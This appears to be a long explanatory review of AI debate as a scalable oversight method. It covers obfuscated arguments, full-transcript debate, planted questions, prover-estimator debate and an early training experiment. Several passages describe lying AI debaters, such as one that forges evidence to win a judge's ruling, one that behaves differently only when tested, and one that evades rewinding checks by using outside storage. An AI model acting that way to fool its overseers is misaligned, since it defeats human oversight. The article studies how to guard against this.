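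The choice of baseline matters too. One pair in mathematics scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. But its judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution with no further argument. For that pair, debate avoided the harm done by a persuasive adviser but did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people and AI models on obscure questions about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The human judges lacked information, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of a strong model raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant did not improve it. Judges were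 choosing between two statements, so their accuracy after debate was only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The AI judges mostly had the information already, and several started with an accuracy of around 85% or higher. Debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Another's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that change could have been due to chance. The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs, which made them confidently wrong. After debate, one of these judges' accuracy dropped from 13.1% to 8.1%, while another's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may be harder to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to stay in character and to change their minds for a good enough reason.

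Voting helped the human judges, whose group verdicts went from 43.1% correct before the debates to 62.5% after them. Expanding a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy, as one would expect if copies of the same model make the same errors.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge who cannot settle a leaf claim could decline to rule. In the October 2026 study, 61.3% of people's judgements after a debate were correct. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of them. Out of every 1,000 judgements, this cutoff discards 318 wrong ones and 406 correct ones.

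Confidence is an imperfect filter because people are overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. Judges who are confidently wrong have the most need to abstain but see no reason to.

Michael and colleagues considered a stricter rule for the worst case, under which a judge rules for a debater only when that debater has given positive proof. The drawback is that a debater can't win on a claim that nobody can prove by pointing at something. For example, if Alice claims that no second ship appears anywhere in a story, no quotation can show this. Her evidence is that Bob has read the story, wants to win, and has not quoted a sentence with a second ship in it. A judge who demands positive proof has to ignore this evidence, and so gives up much of what made short debates powerful in the original proposal.

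Irving and colleagues illustrate how a debater could justify a plea of ignorance with a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who wins a long board game. Alice says the game cannot be settled in 100 moves. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win within that limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, Alice was wrong to plead ignorance. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice the opposite mistake, in which a debater should admit ignorance but does not, and its opponent cannot show the judge why it should.

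Abstaining also affects training, because debaters get no reward for being right about kinds of claims the judge never rules on. In early trials that allowed draws, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

### Perfect evidence in the wrong place

All these remedies assume that a debater shows the judge which leaf claim is in dispute. That assumption was reasonable in the story experiments, where an honest debater could reread the text. It fails in the debate about whether N is prime, where the judge can already check every leaf claim but Alice doesn't know which one to dispute.

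Suppose the judge had a perfectly reliable machine for testing possible factors. If it tested a million numbers every second for the age of the universe, it would cover fewer than one in 10²⁷⁶ of the candidates. Each time Alice guessed, the machine would almost certainly show, correctly, that her number does not divide N, and that result would support Bob. Irving's rule for overriding the judge would have no error to correct, because the judge's answers about the leaves would already be right.

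## Writing out the whole argument, or testing the debater

Bob's false claim that N is prime goes unrefuted because nobody writes out the 10³⁰⁰ divisions it depends on. Before developing prover-estimator debate, researchers considered two remedies. One is to make a debater write out the whole argument so that the opponent can check every line. The other is to test whether the debater can answer the kind of question the argument relies on.

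### One wrong step in a full transcript

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* develops the first idea. For a judge who always answers the same question in the same way, the rules are short:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work, including a prediction of the judge's answer wherever a step calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

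In the caffeine example, Alice must exclude studies with clear flaws and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. Suppose she finds 400 studies and excludes number 57 as clearly flawed, quoting the passage that persuaded her. Bob predicts that a person would see no clear flaw, so he challenges that exclusion. The judge reads the passage and decides, and nobody has to look at the other 399 studies.

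Bob has to find the step that introduced the mistake. If Alice was wrong to drop study 57, the average she calculates later is wrong too, even though her arithmetic is correct for the studies she kept. A judge who looked only at the calculation would approve it.

The judge answers at most one question, however long the transcript is. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The extra factor, which is about 20 for a million steps, comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript. The honest debater wins even if the liar has unlimited computation, whereas in the 2018 theorem the honest debater needed unlimited computation too. "Doubly-efficient" means that the protocol limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater.

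Alice can propose and justify a plan if the researcher does not supply one, and her transcript then includes a check of each step in the justification. This extends the guarantee to versions of NP and MA in which the checker may ask for human judgements. Barnes and Christiano had concluded that MA was the limit for debaters who can compute only in polynomial time, so the new rules reach that limit but do not exceed it. The advantage of these rules is that they save human time. A person training a model to draft contracts, for example, would rule on a few sentences instead of reading every contract.

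People make these rulings only during training. Afterwards the two systems still debate, but without a human judge, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a flaw is "clear", so a second version of the rules treats the judge's answer as if it came from a person picked at random. Alice now writes down a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that this person would call study 57 clearly flawed.

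The transcript still needs a definite answer before the work can continue, so the debaters toss a weighted coin. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more. If Alice picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.81, the total is 1.43 and the result is 0.43, which is below 0.75, so they treat the study as flawed. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot rig the result.

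If Bob thinks 3/4 is badly wrong, he stops the debate and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the answer at the end of the transcript stands.

Under these rules the debater with the correct answer wins at least 60% of the time. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

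The guarantee requires that small errors in the probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer. In the paper's example, a thousand people answer a yes-or-no survey question. One wrong answer changes the percentage of yeses by only 0.1 points, but it reverses the result if the researcher wants to know whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A number K measures this sensitivity, and the number of human answers needed grows with K² instead of with the length of the transcript, T. The method therefore saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

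The constant here is large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published proof require the raters' share to be within about 0.17 percentage points of Alice's figure. Measuring the share that precisely takes about 20 million human answers for a single dispute. The theorem shows how the number of human answers grows, but a practical version would need much looser tolerances.

### Why the flaw cannot hide, and what that costs

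An honest debater who can work out the right answer can also find the line where a liar's transcript goes wrong. Bob can do the same work as Alice and compare his transcript with hers, because each step is either mechanical or a human judgement that, in the model, both debaters can predict.

The argument about N fails under these rules. To argue by trial division that N is prime, a liar would have to write out every division, which no computer could do. The Miller–Rabin test is much shorter, but the liar would have to falsify a line of it, and the opponent could find that line by running the same test.

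The drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument. Li and colleagues point out that when the rules are applied to a claim tree, the judge has to answer only one question, but the debaters' work still grows with the number of leaf claims. A computer can handle a tree with 100,000 leaves, but a tree with ten subclaims per claim and 15 levels has 10¹⁵ leaves.

A person must also be able to judge every step, which may make the transcript far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a case where the human-checkable version of the argument is about as long as all the text a model was trained on. The model may have learned shortcuts from that text that let it answer almost immediately. Even if the honest debater is guaranteed to need only slightly more time than the human-checkable version takes, that guarantee is useless in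 practice in this case.

So full transcripts remove obfuscation by limiting debate to arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full. That may be enough for a literature review, because the plan consists of steps a person could have followed. It is much less likely to be enough for the X-ray debate, where Alice did not reach her answer by such steps.

### How little of the transcript the judge must read

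A judge who answers only one question may still have to read a lot to find and understand it. To measure this reading, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Their basic method breaks a computation into logic gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, Alice's output for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. With 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total, 20 for Bob's number and one for each of the other three values.

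The main theorem is that, for every problem debate can decide with a polynomial-time judge, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. No method could do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the input. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions, so k must be at least about 20 for an input of a million bits.

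Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 queries would be enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is the best case, because the theorem allows any fixed multiple of the logarithm. If checking the debate took a circuit of 10¹² gates, their formula would give 43 bits, which a person could still read in seconds.

The result shows that the judge's reading time need not be the obstacle, even when the transcript is enormous. It does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computation. Bob has to know which gate is wrong before he can give its number. The judge in this model also checks simple logic and never makes a human judgement. The paper leaves open what happens with limited debaters, and with a judge who has to consult human values.

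### Why the judge has to be a black box

A single untrusted AI system can in theory convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992. Debate needs a second system because Shamir's method requires a formula for everything the checker does, and nobody has a formula for human judgement.

The method turns logic into arithmetic. It represents true as 1 and false as 0, so "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. If x is 5 and y is 7, the first equals 35 and the second equals −23. The checker tests the prover's claims at randomly chosen numbers, where a false claim about even one true-or-false case almost always produces a mismatch.

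A person can say whether study 57 is clearly flawed, and the formal model encodes that question as a string of zeros and ones. Shamir's method would need the person's answer after a 5 had replaced one of the zeros, but that string doesn't encode any question. Li and colleagues say that using such methods would essentially require being able to "read the code" of human judgement, which they consider implausible.

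Formal work on debate therefore treats the judge as a black box that anyone can question but whose inner workings nobody can use. A result "relativises" if it remains true whatever black box everyone has access to. The 2018 debate theorem relativises because its proof only needs H to give answers, but Shamir's theorem does not relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the rule that UK AISI's alignment team draws from this: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize".

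Chen and colleagues would still prefer not to use a second debater, since debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation involving a black box. If the outcome depends on every answer from the judge, the checker has to check them all. But they show that one prover is enough when changing a small fraction of the answers would not change the outcome. A liar then has to falsify more than that fraction, so random spot checks are likely to find a false answer.

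*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by letting the checker return the prover to an earlier saved state and ask it something else. In the paper's test, the black box was a classifier of handwritten digits. The checker asked the classifier a median of about 76 questions, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The prover still has to carry out the whole computation, so this method, too, fails when the human-checkable argument is too long to write.

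### Planting a question with a known answer

The second idea is meant for recursive debates. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting the honest debater test whether the opponent can answer the kind of questions the argument depends on.

In the factoring debate, Alice cannot tell which of Bob's two ranges contains a factor of N. But she can choose two new secret 300-digit primes and multiply them to get another number, N′. She then shows N′ to a copy of Bob that has not seen the debate and asks whether the lower range contains a factor of N′. Alice knows the answer because she chose the primes, but the copy has no feasible way to work it out.

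If the copy answers wrongly, Alice can make the rest of the debate about N′. She knows its factors, so she can go straight to the false leaf claim, which the judge can check with one division. If the copy answers correctly, Alice has to go back to Bob's original argument and dispute one of its steps. A copy that guesses between two equally likely ranges will be right half the time, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all of ten planted numbers.

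Alice never finds the flaw in the argument about N. She wins by showing that Bob claims to know things he does not know.

Planting works only if the challenger can produce a question together with its secret answer and the opponent cannot tell planted questions from real ones. If Alice chose her primes in an unusual way, Bob might notice and admit ignorance only when he was being tested. The copy of Bob must also have no record of the debate. Guan and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if a cheating system has outside storage that rewinding does not reset, and a copy that could read Bob's notes would cause the same problem here.

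### When planting is as hard as solving

The first condition fails for some problems. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the output. One such problem is to find, for a given string x, a second string w such that hashing the two together produces all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w with a single hash, but finding one that works would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts for a 256-bit hash.

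To plant a puzzle of this kind, Alice needs an x for which she already knows a suitable w. Finding such a pair is as hard as solving the puzzle. If Bob's argument relied on claims about which of these puzzles have solutions, Alice could not test him.

Planting becomes easy with a small change, where the puzzle gives both x and a target string, y, and asks for a w that produces y. Alice can choose x and w at random, hash them, and use the result as y. Without seeing w, Bob cannot feasibly tell her target from a random string. The difference seems to be that Alice can choose the output, as she can when she multiplies two primes and accepts whatever number results.

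The post describes one possible general way to give the challenger this freedom. Suppose that for every kind of problem in the debate, the opposite problem came up about as often. Alice could then pick a random question and a random candidate solution, and give Bob a problem that her candidate already answers. She would ask him to find a solution if the candidate worked, or to find something that fails if it didn't.

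This assumption would require debaters to solve problems that are far too hard. Finding a route between two towns that is at most 50 kilometres long is easy, even on a large map. The opposite problem, finding a route of more than 50 kilometres that never visits a town twice, has no known fast method that works on every map. An honest debater who could find short routes would therefore face questions that no debater could be expected to answer.

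### The debater who says "I don't know"

A reader of the post raised the simpler objection that Bob's fresh copy could say it doesn't know the factors of N′. Bob might know the factors of N because he chose it himself, so he could be confident about N and honestly not know the factors of N′.

The reply was that the rules would need a guarantee that the planted and real questions are about equally hard. Repeated answers of "I don't know" would then be evidence that Bob cannot answer the real question either. But nobody had found a useful way to state that guarantee, and the reply conceded that "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through".

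The factoring debate shows why it is difficult to state. Suppose N really is prime and Bob is honest. He knows from the primality test that neither range contains a factor, so he can make both claims with confidence. If Alice, now the liar, plants a composite N′, Bob's copy has to say it doesn't know which range contains the factor. A rule that counted this against him would make an honest debater lose. The two numbers look alike to the judge, but Bob can tell them apart with the same test that made him confident about N.

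Planted questions depend on mathematical problems that are easy to create and hard to solve. The post gives no equivalent for questions such as whether a study's methods are sound, so planted questions remain a proposal with some working examples.

### Unverifiable leaf claims under both methods

Suppose only Alice and Bob have seen the raw data behind study 57. In the full transcript, Alice writes that the researchers did not drop any participants after seeing the results. Bob knows that they did, and he points to this leaf claim as false. The judge asks human raters to check it, but they have only the published article, so the judge cannot settle the dispute.

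Under the theorem, this does not count as a failure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of this kind define the correct answer by human judgement. If three quarters of raters would read the article and find no problem, the "honest" answer in the model is 3/4, whatever the raw data show. Training would reward Alice for predicting the raters, even when she knew they were wrong. The paper instead allows for checks that pass false claims and for people who carry out checks incorrectly, but someone has to estimate how often each happens.

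The black box in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* can include search results or sensor readings as well as human opinion. If the judge could query the archive that holds the raw data, Alice's claim would become an ordinary leaf claim that one query could settle. But this would depend on access to the archive, which the judge would need under any rules of debate.

Planted questions test whether a debater can know the answer, but Bob has read the sealed letter, so we already know he can. Alice could write a letter and show it to a copy of Bob, but the judge would have to trust her account of what it contained. A test might work if the judge wrote some of the letters and Bob could not tell which. If Bob reported every 40 as 60, the judge would notice when he misreported one of those letters. But the judge would have to imitate real letters well enough to fool Bob, who may be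 much better than people at spotting fakes.

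## Probability estimates in place of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Neither has to find the flaw, and if neither can, the estimator wins. The method also doesn't need a full transcript or planted questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer. Finding a bug by reading a program is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the program's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If the program is one giant function, the reviewer might say that each part is probably fine but that the whole probably isn't. The programmer then has to show that the reviewer is wrong about a particular part, and can't do that without knowing where the bugs are.

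The rules have changed since 2025. The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version has a new definition of stability and new scoring.

### The rules, with a bridge as the example

Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice says that a bridge's weight limit is 40 tonnes. Everyone agrees that this is true if at least two of three sources give that figure: the sign on the bridge, the council's records and the insurer's file. The judge can check any one source. The debate runs as follows:

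1. Bob gives the probability that Alice's claim is true. A random draw, which neither debater controls, comes out "true" with that probability. Alice earns 4 points if the draw agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She also names her subclaims, one for each source.
3. Bob gives a probability for each of the eight possible combinations of true and false subclaims, and a second draw picks one combination. If at least two subclaims are true in it, the main claim counts as true for this round. Alice wins or loses up to 6 points, depending on whether she predicted the direction of Bob's error.
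4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The judge checks that source, and Alice wins or loses up to 9 points.

In steps 3 and 4, Alice gains or loses the stake multiplied by the distance between Bob's figure and the result, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Suppose Bob's first figure was 30% and Alice called it too low. If the draw in step 3 makes the claim true, she gains 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 points. If it makes the claim false, she loses 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points. If she says "about right", she neither gains nor loses points.

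Suppose all three sources do say 40. Here is what Alice can expect to earn if she tells the truth and Bob answers in one of three ways:

| Bob's estimates | First draw | Second draw | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 30% for the claim, then 90% for each source | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 30% for the claim, then 36% for each source | 1.2 | 0 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

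In the second row, Bob contradicts himself. If each source has an independent 90% chance of giving 40, the chance that at least two do is 97%, but he earlier put it at 30%. In the third row, he lowers his estimates for the sources to match the 30%, and he then gets a larger penalty from the judge's check. He does best by giving the right probability from the start.

In a larger tree, the subclaim Alice picks becomes the new claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the debate reaches a leaf. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures the argument's stability and is 1.5 in this example. In the paper's units, the last stake is 1 and the first is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. Because later stakes are larger, a truthful Alice who loses points early can win them back once Bob's estimates are checked against the truth.

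As a further safeguard in the judge's check, the evidence for the leaf claim comes from a copy of Alice that has no record of the debate, so Alice can't tailor it to the path the debate has taken.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true.

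These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing on average from the second draw. She has to pick one subclaim and bet that its 90% estimate is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she wins a tenth of the stake nine times in ten and loses nine tenths of it the other time, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says "too high", the gains and losses swap and the average is still zero.

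In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim, and he would have had a one in ten chance of being right. Now Alice would have to find it, and she can't either.

Bob does need to know what Alice knows. If she knew that three of the ten subclaims were true, she could pick one of those every time and gain a tenth of the stake. To prevent this, Bob has to give those three a probability of 100% and each of the other seven about 86%. He doesn't need to know more than Alice does about the other seven.

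The debate about N, the product of two secret primes, works the same way, except that Alice now claims that N is prime. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives her claim a probability of 0%. Suppose she splits the possible factors into two ranges, and N's smaller prime factor is equally likely to be in either. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and gives each range a 50% chance of being that one.

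This is why Bob has to give probabilities for combinations. If he treated the two ranges like separate coin tosses, he would be giving a 25% chance that neither contains a factor. That would contradict his statement that N is certainly not prime, and Alice could collect points for it.

Alice picks a range and splits it again. After ten rounds, Bob gives the range she has reached a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the factor. After 1,000 rounds, only one number is left, and he gives it about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of dividing N. The judge does the division and finds that it doesn't, so Alice earns about 1/10³⁰⁰ of the final stake. To earn more, she would have to find a factor. (Bob could treat a true argument this delicate in the same way, so an honest prover needs a sturdier one.)

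### The soundness theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do something similar against any argument. Take any strategy for Alice, any distribution of questions and any small tolerance η. There is then a strategy for Bob, not much more expensive than Alice's own, that limits her average reward:

Alice's average reward ≤ (fraction of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

With the points used for the bridge, if Alice answers a quarter of the questions falsely, she averages at most 3 points plus the tolerance, however she builds her claim trees and even if she fills them with subclaims that nobody can settle. She averages at least 4 if she always answers correctly and her arguments are sturdy.

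The theorem measures how much computation Bob's strategy requires by counting the gates in a circuit, where any gate may query Alice. It therefore depends on the usual assumption that the debaters are evenly matched.

### Estimates that pass for the truth

Bob's estimates in the factoring debate are inaccurate. He gives a 50% probability that a range contains a factor, when it either does or doesn't. The estimates still work because Alice can't predict which way they are wrong.

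Suppose, for example, that a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days, and it rains on 300 of them. A tester gets a list of the days with either the real weather or weather chosen by a coin weighted to the forecast, and has to say which it is. A tester who can't predict which days will be wet can't tell the two lists apart. A tester with a barometer can do better, because real rain follows falls in pressure and the coin's rain doesn't. To pass this tester's check, the forecaster has to use a barometer too.

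*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) turns this into a definition. A forecast passes if no test in a chosen class behaves differently, by more than a small margin δ, on real outcomes than on outcomes drawn from the forecast. If the class contains every efficient computation, no scientist can refute the forecast by observation. For Bob, the class contains only tests that Alice could carry out with a few extra steps.

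The proof uses the fact that Alice's reward is one of these tests. In each round, her reward depends on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. Replacing these with the true answers to the subclaims would change her average reward by at most δ, because a larger change would distinguish the drawn answers from the true ones.

With the true answers in place, the main claim also takes its true value. Alice then gains only if she can predict whether Bob's earlier estimate for that claim was too high or too low. But that estimate had to pass the same kind of test in the previous round, so she gains at most another δ. She therefore gains less than 2δ per round on average, and Bob can make δ small enough to keep her total below η. With ten rounds and a tolerance of 1%, δ has to be about 0.05%.

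That leaves the first draw, which rewards Alice when a sample from Bob's estimate agrees with her answer. This happens as often as her answer is correct, to within δ, and the reward gives the first term of the limit.

### What the estimator costs

The proof still has to show that suitable estimates exist and that a small circuit can produce them. It starts with a version of Bob that gives every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. If Alice has a test that distinguishes these estimates from the truth, the construction adjusts them slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this step if there is another such test. This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a prediction through a series of small corrections.

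Suppose Bob assigns 50% probability to every claim that a piece of code is correct, and Alice notices that these claims are usually false for loops. The first correction lowers Bob's estimates for loops. If Alice can also tell that loops with tests are usually correct, a later correction raises his estimates for loops with tests.

A known theorem about gradient descent limits how long this can continue. With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations, and the number of corrections is at most a constant multiple of 2^q/δ². Each correction also has to adjust every combination, which brings in another factor of 2^q, and the proof allows one more for writing out the whole set of probabilities. The circuit for Bob has a size of at most some constant multiple of

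q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) grows very quickly:

| Subclaims per claim (q) | 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | about 1.1 billion |
| 20 | about 10¹⁸ |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant. A debater could repeatedly split claims into two subclaims instead of splitting one into ten at once, but each added level shrinks the first stake, 1/ρ^(d+1). The tolerance η has to be smaller than that stake, or it would hide the difference between a truthful Alice and a lying one. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, the first stake is 1/4,096. Since the computation required grows with 1/η², a stake that small multiplies it by more than 16 million.

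For a fixed q, if ρ is much smaller than q, the method takes less computation than writing out the whole argument once the tree is large enough. The formula gives only an upper limit, and a trained neural network might estimate well enough with far less computation. How small Bob's circuit could be is an open question.

### Why nobody can run the construction

Each correction requires comparing Bob's estimates with the true answers, and if those were available, a debate would be unnecessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their algorithm "cannot be run" because getting the answers would take exponential computation. They use it only to prove that a good estimator exists.

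The finished circuit contains a list of corrections, each specifying a test to run and a direction in which to move the estimates. It doesn't need the true answers, and Bob can follow the list even if he couldn't write it himself.

In practice, training has to find an equally good estimator from the rewards alone, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau also asked Barnes whether proving that small circuits exist might be "too weak to be practically relevant". Barnes replied but didn't settle the question.

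The list also works for only one version of Alice, because if training changes how she argues, her tests change and Bob needs a new list. The theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg game, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. A second theorem shows that if Alice can nearly always find a sturdy argument and answer every subclaim in it, she answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium of this game.

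Li and colleagues consider this much weaker than the usual aim of debate research, which is to make honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does. They also expect it to be harder to train for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns by debating an opponent who has nearly caught up with her.

They also suggest using Alice's average reward to judge whether training has worked, since it should fall below a known level if she often answers falsely. But this holds only if Bob is close to his best response. A high reward could mean that Alice is truthful or that Bob estimates badly, and developers would need some way to tell which.

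### An average over questions

The limit on Alice's reward is an average over all training questions. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and ten are about encryption. Bob could do very badly on those ten and still pass every test to within about 2%. Alice could then give false answers to all ten without noticeably reducing her reward.

This matters less in training, which adjusts a model according to its rewards over many debates, than when someone wants to rely on the outcome of a single debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the reward as "correlated with correctness, but imperfectly so", and say they have not shown that the judge can tell who is right on every question.

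In July 2026, they believed that this kind of guarantee could only hold on average. In October, four of the paper's six authors published different rules for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each question separately. The new rules drop the probability estimates. Instead, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, with odds he works out from the structure of Alice's argument.

### The judge's ruling counts as the truth

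In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with the judge's ruling on a leaf claim. That ruling is correct by definition, as in the theorem about full transcripts, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answers higher up the tree in terms of the leaves. Alice's answer is therefore correct, in the theorem's sense, if it matches the one the judge's rulings imply.

Suppose the sign on the bridge says 60, but Alice convinces the judge that it says 40 by showing a forged photograph. Bob knows the photograph is forged, so he gives the subclaim about the sign a probability of 5%. Alice calls this too low and earns 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 points, more than twice what she would have averaged by telling the truth to an honest Bob. If Bob had said 100%, he would have lost nothing in this round.

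Training would therefore teach Bob to predict what the judge will accept. If the judge would also accept forged council records and a forged insurer's file, Bob's best estimate for the main claim is 100%. Alice then earns the same 4 points she would earn if the limit really were 40. Having a fresh copy of Alice supply the evidence doesn't help, because the copy can produce the same forgery every time.

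A judge's mistake can do a lot of damage because the stakes are highest at the leaves. If the first stake is 1/4,096, a single wrong ruling that Alice foresees and Bob doesn't can earn her as much as 4,096 correct answers would.

The theorem covers only questions for which the judge would accept a proof of "yes" or a proof of "no", but not both. If a sealed letter contains either 40 or 60, the question of whether it contains 60 can fall outside the theorem. A judge who believed every confident report would accept both proofs, and one who believed none would accept neither, so the theorem wouldn't apply in either case. If the judge believes reports of 60 but not of 40, the theorem applies, but the "correct" answer is "yes" even if the letter contains 40.

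Charlie Steiner raised a related problem in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose the judge tends to accept claims that sound positive and reject claims that sound negative. Bob could try to predict these rulings, but they may be inconsistent, and Alice chooses the subclaims.

For example, suppose a safety method passed 90 of its 100 tests. The judge might accept the method if Alice's subclaims describe the 90 passes and reject it if they describe the 10 failures. Under the July 2026 rules, Alice sees Bob's probability estimate for the main claim before she splits it into subclaims. If Bob says 50%, she can call it too low and describe the passes, or call it too high and describe the failures, and she benefits either way. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each claim has a single correct answer, which a biased judge may not provide.

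Irving replied that such a bias can spoil even the full computation that debate shortens. He worried, for example, about using AI systems for safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

Irving's proposal to let Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions might help, but the post describing it assumes debaters with unlimited computation. If Bob has to be efficient, he can overrule only sets of questions that a small circuit can describe. Irving's intuition was that the two ideas could be combined in some useful form, "but not with confidence". In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed systematic errors by the judge as a problem for future work.

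*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study of how well systems learn through debate, finds that random errors in the judge's feedback can also reduce accuracy disproportionately. Its model isn't specific to prover-estimator debate, but an estimator that learns from rulings on leaf claims depends on the same kind of feedback.

### A first attempt at training

In June 2026, Guan and Hou published what they describe as the first full experiment of its kind, in which they tried to train language models to play the two roles. The revised rules came out a month later, so the experiment tests the ideas of the 2025 preprint.

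The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages, often several thousand words long. The prover claimed that one answer was correct and split this claim into subclaims. The estimator, which could also read the passage, gave each subclaim a probability. At the leaves, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every training step and the prover in every fifth, following the advice to let the estimator catch up. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

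They trained the estimator in a simpler way. The AI judge labelled subclaims as true or false, and training reduced the squared difference between the estimator's probabilities and these labels. Such labels would be missing when a debate is really needed, since nobody can label the subclaims of an obfuscated argument.

The estimator still learned very little. Its accuracy stayed close to 0.6, where chance would be 0.5, and the errors in its probabilities fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Guan and Hou thought an untrained prover would probably have done about as well.

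With larger models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the estimator's errors still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model needed 200 gigabytes of graphics memory and took four days to complete 120 training steps.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could have looked for the answer in the passage. Poor subclaims also made the AI judge's rulings noisier, which made it harder for the estimator to learn. A poor estimator, in turn, gave the prover little useful feedback.

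Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't automatically produce the intended behaviour when models learn by gradient descent. They call the failures structural rather than a result of using small models, but the limitations they list make this hard to establish. The models were small, limited compute kept the trees shallow, and nothing in the training directly rewarded well-formed subclaims. Guan and Hou also ran no test with a deliberately hidden flaw and didn't measure obfuscation. Since the models failed to learn even on ordinary questions, the experiment can't show how the protocol would cope with an obfuscated argument.

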